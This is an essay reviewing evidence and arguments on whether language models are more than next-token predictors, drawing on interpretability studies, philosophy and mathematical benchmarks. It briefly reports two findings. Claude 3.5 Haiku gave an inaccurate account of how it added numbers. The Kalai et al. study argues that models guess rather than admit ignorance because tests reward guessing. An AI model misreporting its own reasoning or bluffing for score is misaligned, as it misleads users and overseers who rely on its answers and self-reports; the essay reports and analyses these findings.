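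The method finds only concepts that a single token can name, and the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Exchanging small numbers often failed, either because the model handles them elsewhere or because the method finds the wrong directions for them. The paper compares the J-space with a theory of consciousness from neuroscience but takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

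Anthropic's researchers made all of these traces and exchanges on the company's own models. Outsiders don't have the parameters, so they can't repeat the experiments on Claude, and Anthropic has an interest in results that make its products look both capable and open to inspection. There has been some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (2026, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*), two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, had several rounds of discussion with one of the Anthropic paper's authors in late May and early June 2026, and that paper changed partly in response. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues have also published traces of line breaking in open models from Google and Alibaba. These examples help check the methods, but they don't check the particular numbers for Claude.

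### How far simple word counts go

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, asked how much of a transformer's behaviour looks like counting. He used rules based on up to seven of the most recent tokens. Each rule keeps some of those tokens, ignores others, and allows any token in the remaining positions. It predicts the token that most often followed that pattern in the training text. For example, "play" most often follows a full stop, any word and then "loved to". In one children's story, both this rule and the transformer predicted "play" after "Roxy loved to", but the story continued with "climb".

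For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule had the same top choice as the transformer 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. These figures give some support to the sceptical view, because a fairly simple count matches a large share of a language model's predictions on ordinary text.

But Nguyen chose from 378 rules after seeing the transformer's predictions. A single rule fixed in advance, which uses the longest recent phrase that occurred in the training text, matched the transformer's predictions on only 57% of tokens in the stories. Something still has to select the right rule for each context, and Nguyen says his rules describe the predictions without explaining them. A network that did keep track of Roxy would also predict "play" there. His models were small, with 160 million parameters for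 the stories and 1.4 billion for Wikipedia, and he thinks leading models clearly go well beyond such rules.

Their development during training supports the same conclusion. The transformer's predictions first moved closer to rules that use only a few tokens, then away from them and towards rules that use more. Transformers can represent any n-gram model, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that when the probabilities in the training data are arbitrary, transformers learn these models less accurately than a program that just counts n-grams. A network that mainly stored counts should do well on that task.

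### Arithmetic from partial rules

Arithmetic gives the sceptics a better case, because a model could have learned a correct procedure for it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorized table of single-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school, rather than the method it had used.

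*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) likewise attributes arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that together favour the right answer. One neuron, for instance, fits a rule for results between 4 and 6. The numbers it promotes most strongly include "5", "05" and "005", but also "948" and "891". The answer comes from the overlapping effects of many such neurons, none of which performs addition by itself.

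This is good evidence that a model can do a task without using the method people would use. Partial rules can also fail where too few of them apply, so a model that adds two-digit numbers correctly may not have a procedure for numbers of any length. But rules about sizes and last digits can also work where no sum is visible. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, the year the model predicted. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had applied its partial rule to a publication date, which a memorized list of sums could not do by itself.

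### Which tests the cases meet

On Harding's three tests, the cases come out as follows:

| Case | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Yes | Not clearly shown | Not clearly shown |
| Dates | Yes | In a few examples | In a few examples |
| The state containing Dallas | Yes, on the prompts traced | Yes | Yes |
| Unspoken steps in the 2026 tests | Yes | In most trials | In most trials |
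| Planned rhyme | Yes, in about half the poems | Yes | Unclear |
| Character count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Last digits in addition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The character count has the strongest support. The researchers measured it over many texts, showed that erasing it harms little besides the prediction of line breaks, inserted false counts, and found a natural input that makes the model miscount. In the Dallas example, the evidence of misrepresentation is that the model gives California's capital when its activations wrongly indicate California.

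The rhyme is harder to classify. If someone plants "green" and the model then writes a line ending in "green", the model has carried out the planted plan, so it is odd to call the plan an error. A plan is more like an intention than a belief. Yetman, whose criteria don't include misrepresentation, could still count the plan as a representation.

The cases also differ in what the model represents. The count concerns the layout of a text, and the rhyme concerns words the model has yet to write. Only the places, dates and facts about states and spiders concern the world people write about, and these stay fixed while the model reads. A full world model would also track changes. The 2021 probes for chests and keys tested for this, using texts in which a statement true at the start may be false a few sentences later.

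## Whether an account of the training objective settles what a model can do

Finding out how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin took a research team, a second network and a series of interventions. Some critics consider such work unnecessary, because they think the way developers train a language model already settles what it can do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers trained the model only to predict the next token.
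2. A system has only the capacities that its training objective names.
3. So the model can predict tokens, but it can't reason, represent the world or do anything else.

Keller and Eisenmann find this reasoning in a 2023 statement by David Leslie that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". Leslie concluded that the models lack basic capacities for semantics. *Against LLM Reductionism* objects that phrases such as "just autocomplete" contain some truth but also imply claims that are false or far from obvious, such as that models only memorize.

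A training objective only scores predictions, so models with the same objective can have different capacities. Counting how often each word follows another gives a bigram model the lowest cross-entropy loss that any bigram model can reach on its training text. Training a transformer on the same text lowers the same loss. But after "The man with the children", only the transformer can use "man" to choose "is", because a bigram model predicts each word from the previous word alone. What a model can do also depends on its design, its data and the parameters that training produces.

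Keller and Eisenmann use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A training objective describes the problem, but whether a network has a world model depends on its procedure.

### Describing a system in simpler terms

Millière and Buckner call the critics' mistake the "Redescription Fallacy", which is to argue that a system can't have some cognitive capacity because its operations can be described in simpler terms. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and a brain can think even though it is a collection of cells that fire.

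They add that such an argument is valid if there is evidence that a system fitting that description can't have the capacity. Such evidence exists for a bigram model, because the description specifies that the model receives only the previous word. The description "next-token predictor" specifies only a model's output, so it sets no comparable limit.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why critics describe language models at the level of tokens and not at a lower level. At a lower level, a model only multiplies and adds numbers, but nobody concludes from this that it has nothing to do with words. They also question what calling a model a next-token predictor explains. Suppose one system answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball system can list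 the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg.

A critic could answer that the two systems had different training texts. That is a good explanation, but it is based on the data, not the objective. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's own explanation is that a model learns a network of associations among tokens. A sceptic could accept this, since such a network might contain only regularities among words. Their argument shows that "just next-token prediction" explains little, but it doesn't show that a model represents anything beyond text.

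A more cautious critic might accept that a model could reason but say that we don't need reasoning to explain its output, because token prediction already does. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that this objection works only if the two explanations compete and token prediction is the better one. Often they don't compete. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is both a token-prediction task and an arithmetic problem, and one way to do well at it is to add.

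Token prediction is also a poor explanation because it fits every possible output. Suppose a model passes the Sally-Anne test, in which a character looks for an object that someone moved while she was away. If the model tracks what characters believe, it should pass other tests of the same kind, but if we know only that it predicts tokens, we have no reason to expect either success or failure. Some critics expect a model to fail when the details of such a test change, but Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues trace this expectation to a separate hypothesis, that the model matches surface patterns.

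They accept the critics' argument in one case, a model's descriptions of feelings. Human text is full of descriptions of pain and joy, so a network trained on it would probably produce them whether or not it felt anything. For a similar reason, a model's statements about its own reasoning are weak evidence of how it reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the textbook method of addition when it had used a different one. This objection doesn't apply to experiments that change a network's activations, because they don't rely on what the model says about itself.

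### The comparison with evolution

The blogger Scott Alexander compares the training objective to natural selection in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a maths problem is not thinking about either. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy makes that decision with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction. Alexander argues that next-token prediction similarly shaped the computation inside a language model, but that this computation need not look like guessing tokens from their frequencies. His example is how Claude stores a character count on a curve and turns the curve to find the end of a line.

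A system can have capacities that its objective doesn't specify, and natural selection is a clear example. It favours traits that lead to more descendants, yet it has produced eyes, birdsong and people who can do algebra. Keller and Eisenmann make the same comparison, noting that animals under pressure to survive and reproduce came to defend territory and form social bonds.

The comparison between natural selection and next-token training shows that a simple objective can lead to complicated thought, but it is much weaker evidence that language models think. Natural selection also produced ticks and grasses, which reproduce very well without such thought. A simple objective usually doesn't lead to complicated thought, and the comparison can't show whether next-token training has.

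Alexander himself calls the comparison "slightly off". Evolution produced the human capacity to learn, so its counterpart is the company that designs a model. He thinks next-token training is closer to predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. On this account, a child learns to add partly because adding lets the child predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

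This version compares things of the same kind, but it depends on a theory of the brain being correct. Alexander admits that his story about the child is oversimplified and that the match with next-token training is not exact. He also doesn't discuss there that a child can push a cup to see what happens, whereas a network in pretraining never affects the text it reads.

He then suggests that the inside of a language model "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". The line-break example doesn't support this, since a character count describes the layout of a page. The suggestion rests mainly on the idea that a world model would be useful for prediction.

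### Shanahan's more careful version

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan takes a more careful position than the view he is often quoted to support, that language models are "just" next-token predictors. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) considers a model that continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan says the user is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. He argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

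Shanahan calls it an "engineering fact" that a language model predicts tokens, even when it solves reasoning problems that were not in its training text. But he also says that the model could not solve such problems by cutting and pasting fragments of text, and that it represents an unimaginably complex distribution.

Shanahan also doesn't think the training objective settles how far to trust a model's reasoning. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, is trustworthy because the steps of its computation correspond to valid steps of logic. He writes that to trust a language model's arguments fully, someone would have to reverse-engineer the model and find a mechanism of that kind. His version of "just next-token prediction" therefore leaves the question of mechanism to researchers who study the model's activations.

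Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects the reductionist reading outright. He had written that many tasks that demand intelligence in people can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and says he should have written "cast as". The paper discusses when to use words such as "belief". A bare language model is a function from text to probabilities and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A simple chatbot produces behaviour, but it can't walk over to a pot, see whether it is full of water and report back. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" belongs in situations where such checks are possible. He finds it more appropriate as engineers add images, web access, the ability to run code and control of a robot.

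Most of this is compatible with finding a world model in a network's activations, but one claim in the 2022 paper may not be. Shanahan wrote there that no internal mechanism of a bare model can be sensitive to whether the sentences it predicts are true. He was right if he meant that a model can't check a sentence against the world without input from the world, but there is evidence against him if he meant that true and false sentences can't be told apart from the model's activations. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which the activations in one layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, were enough to separate unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy. That result meets Harding's test of information, but not yet the test of use.

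People who use language models for demanding work still often define them briefly as next-token predictors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, in a chapter on how to direct such models through specific tasks. This is acceptable as a definition.

### From the objective to understanding

Others start from the same objective and reach the opposite conclusion. Sutskever argued that predicting text well requires understanding what produced it, and Alexander made a similar guess about world models. Shanahan presents, but rejects, a general form of the argument: neural networks can approximate any computable function, so, with enough data and computing power, training may discover mechanisms that deserve names such as "knowledge" if they are the best way to predict.

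Both this argument and the critics' argument infer from the training objective whether a model represents the world. But even if a world model would lower the loss, training may not produce one. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes learned poor maps, while the one trained on random walks learned a good map, although all had the same objective.

An incentive is still a good reason to look for a mechanism, as it was with Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case for grammar. Studies of activations suggest that language models group words into phrases, so that "of the Netherlands" belongs with "the capital city", although nobody trained them to do this. Van Dijk and colleagues find this unsurprising because the training text contains so much information about grammar. But the evidence for the grouping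 came from the measurements. The same reasoning about incentives would have sounded just as convincing if researchers had found only a long list of word pairs.

### Whether post-training changes the objective

The critics' other premise is that developers trained the model *only* to predict tokens. The journalist Kelsey Piper disputes this in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She gave GPT-2, which has had no post-training, the words "who was the president in 1880". It continued with an invented story about a president who resigned. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it wrote about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. A current chat system would answer the question, and in verse if asked. Piper concludes that such a system has the ability to predict text, but that this ability does not define what it is.

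Her example of a chat model writing deliberately surprising text on request is less convincing. This behaviour seems odd for a machine that always gives the most likely word, but surprising text is likely after a request for it. A sceptic can therefore describe the behaviour as token prediction too.

Piper also says that almost all the intelligent behaviour of AI systems comes from later training. Her comparison of GPT-2 with current systems can't show this, because they also differ in size and data, and GPT-2 is, as she acknowledges, a weak model from 2019. Shanahan describes how a base model can answer questions without further training. An operator precedes the user's question with a short script in which a knowledgeable assistant politely answers someone, and the model continues the script. Van Dijk and colleagues cite studies suggesting that models learn most of their capabilities in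 pretraining, but they wrote in 2023, before developers made heavy use of training on checked answers.

A reader commenting on Piper's article gives the standard reply that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that later training only shifts their probabilities, and that nearly all the information is in the base model. Shanahan similarly describes a model trained on human ratings as still a model of human text, but slightly skewed. He treats it as equivalent to a base model whose training data included many more texts of the kind raters like.

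The two kinds of training do have different goals. If q is the model's probability distribution and R(y) is the reward for an answer y, then

pretraining lowers: the average of −log q(next token | context), over human text

reinforcement learning raises: the average of R(y), over answers the model itself produces

Suppose that 60% of writers answer a question with a popular myth and 40% answer it correctly, and that each answer is a single token. To minimize the cross-entropy loss, a model should give the myth a probability of 0.6 and the correct answer 0.4, for a loss of 0.97 bits. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the myth earns 0, this model's average reward is 0.4. Raising the probability of the correct answer to 0.99 increases the average reward to 0.99, but it also increases the loss on human text to about 4 bits. The model is now much worse by the standard of pretraining,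 because its probabilities no longer match how often writers give each answer.

The reader's comment is right that the model still assigns a probability to every possible next token. But by the product rule, every random process that writes text can be described this way, including a novelist typing, so "next-token predictor" in this sense doesn't rule out any capacity. If the phrase instead means a system trained only to match human text, it doesn't describe the chat systems of 2026, so neither meaning supports the critics' conclusion.

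Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that post-training gives a language model a new function, because developers optimize it to answer questions and give advice. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its manufacturer started developing it as one, adding colours and moulds. They contrast it with WD-40, which was made to displace water from machine parts and is also widely used as a lubricant. As far as they can tell, its maker has never reworked the basic product for lubrication, so they say that lubrication is not its function.

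This is a reasonable account of what a model is *for*, but it doesn't settle what the model can do. In their own example, they acknowledge that WD-40 lubricates well, whatever its maker designed it to do. A base model could likewise have abilities that nobody intended.

Shanahan offers a thought experiment that supports the same conclusion. He imagines an astronomical number of raters who start with a network that outputs random tokens. They reward any output that contains a meaningful fragment, then longer phrases, and eventually whole sentences. After an immense time, the network would have capabilities comparable to those of a normally trained model, without ever having predicted a text. He concludes that the finished network matters more than the process that made it. If so, researchers have to examine the network itself to find out what it can do.

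### Predictions that failed

Several researchers have used the training objective, or the restriction to text, to predict what language models would be unable to do. In their 2020 paper on form and meaning, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the message about the bear and the sticks from their octopus thought experiment, and asked it to continue "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 failed at both, and they argued that the sum was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, which appeared the same year and was also trained only to predict the next token, could add two-digit numbers almost without error when given a few examples in the prompt.

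Their prediction about arithmetic was therefore wrong, at least as a prediction about answers. They might reply that GPT-3 had not learned what numbers are, and the partial rules for arithmetic that researchers have since found in language models give this reply some support. But the reply then rests on measurements of the mechanism, because the training objective would have been the same if training had produced the method taught at school.

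In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun said that a model trained on text would never learn that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that this would be true however powerful the model became, because no text explains it. Chat models released over the next year or so correctly answered that the object moves with the table.

A correct answer to that exact question is weak evidence, because the interview itself became text that later models could train on. But LeCun's reasoning also overlooked that text can reflect facts it never states. Stories about someone moving a loaded tray, wheeling a trolley or bumping a table with cups on it all depend on how objects move with whatever they rest on.

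Some abilities are also much easier to explain from the training objective after someone has observed them than to predict in advance. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his work, Shanahan says he would not have anticipated in-context learning from next-word prediction, even with a very large collection of text. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. In his 2022 illustration, the prompt gives the examples "brink, brank" to "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" to "spluffy", and the model continues "crick, crack" with "cruck". The objective can explain this ability in hindsight, since lists of similar items are common in human text and a general method for continuing patterns helps to predict them.

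Tests of reasoning about beliefs have had more mixed results. Keller and Eisenmann describe a task in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, correctly inferred that the character would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to recognize that the character could now see the popcorn. A later study found that many such errors came from the model's failure to connect "transparent" with being able to see inside, and many disappeared when the experimenters spelled out that connection. These results are evidence against a robust model of bags and sight in GPT-3.5, but weaker evidence about whether it could represent a belief.

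### Predictions that held

Other predictions based on the training objective have been more accurate. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should make more errors when the correct answer is an improbable string. One of their tests used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding it is mechanical, so a conventional program is equally accurate on every message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable.

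Bayes' rule shows why this might happen:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(answer) × P(coded text | answer)

Suppose a network decodes imperfectly, so its reading of the coded letters favours the correct word over a similar one by only 20 to 1. If the similar word is 100 times as common in that position, the combined odds favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. A network that decoded perfectly would not make this mistake, because the letters would rule out every wrong answer. Predicting the mistake therefore requires an assumption about the network's limits, in addition to the training objective.

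A follow-up study in 2024 tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model was much more accurate than earlier ones on many of the tasks, but it still did better when the correct answer was probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens on those problems. Training for reasoning had therefore reduced the effect of answer probability but not removed it. Newer models have had far more of this training, so o1's results are a poor guide to how large the effect is in them.

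Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues describe an error that looks similar. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. They compare this with a common human error. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built the Ark. The models' error is evidence that familiar text can override the details of a question, but people who make the Moses mistake can still reason.

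Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), derive a different kind of error from the objective. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a network can learn them only from text that states them. If a birthday occurs once in the training text, the network has little to distinguish it from other plausible dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays.

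They then ask why post-training hasn't removed such errors, and blame the way most tests are scored. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, which is better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead costs *c* points, guessing with a probability *p* of being right is worth

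p − (1 − p)c

This is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

This explanation of hallucination doesn't require that a model has patterns of words instead of facts. A well-informed student also guesses when a test has no penalty for wrong answers. Given the objective and the grading, we should expect some false statements even from a model that represents many facts correctly.

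Bender and Koller, and LeCun, made predictions about what no text predictor could ever do, but the training objective gives no basis for such predictions. McCoy and Kalai predicted which answers a model would get wrong more often, and they combined the objective with information about the data, the limits of networks or the scoring of tests.

### What unsolved mathematics can show

Companies rarely publish the text they train models on, so it is hard to tell whether a correct answer was in it. Unsolved problems in mathematics largely avoid this difficulty, because nobody had a solution for a model to copy. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can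 be exactly one unit apart. *About FrontierMath* (2026), by Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, treats this and similar results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

A single success doesn't show how often a system fails, so Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a fixed set of 68 Erdős problems in September, all unsolved as of August. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A correct guess about whether a conjecture is true doesn't count, and neither does text that only sounds like a proof.

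*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem. Each model gets one attempt at a problem and up to 72 hours to work on it (Epoch AI, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). By the end of October, mathematicians or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's count, which includes solutions found with or without AI. All of these solutions appeared after June 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff (the date at which a model's training text ends) of any tested model.

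These results come close to ruling out copying, because the training text would contain no solution to retrieve unless someone had published one that the specialists overlooked. Luck is not a realistic explanation either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens, so no feasible amount of computation would let a system find a valid proof by writing at random. To succeed, the system has to favour useful steps. Even if it only predicts tokens, predicting tokens can include proving theorems that nobody had proved before.

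The results don't show how the system found its proofs. It might represent the mathematical objects and work out what follows from their properties. It might instead have many partial rules about which steps tend to work on which kinds of problem, and try approaches until the checker accepts a proof. Either method could have solved two of the 68 problems. The 66 failures are equally hard to interpret, since every mathematician who had tried those problems had failed too.

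The results also come from complete systems, and GPT-6 Astra has had extensive post-training, so its score doesn't show what pretraining alone can produce. Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for a text predictor. To find out whether a model proves a theorem by representing the objects in it, researchers would have to find and edit those representations, as they did with a model's representations of the discs on an Othello board.
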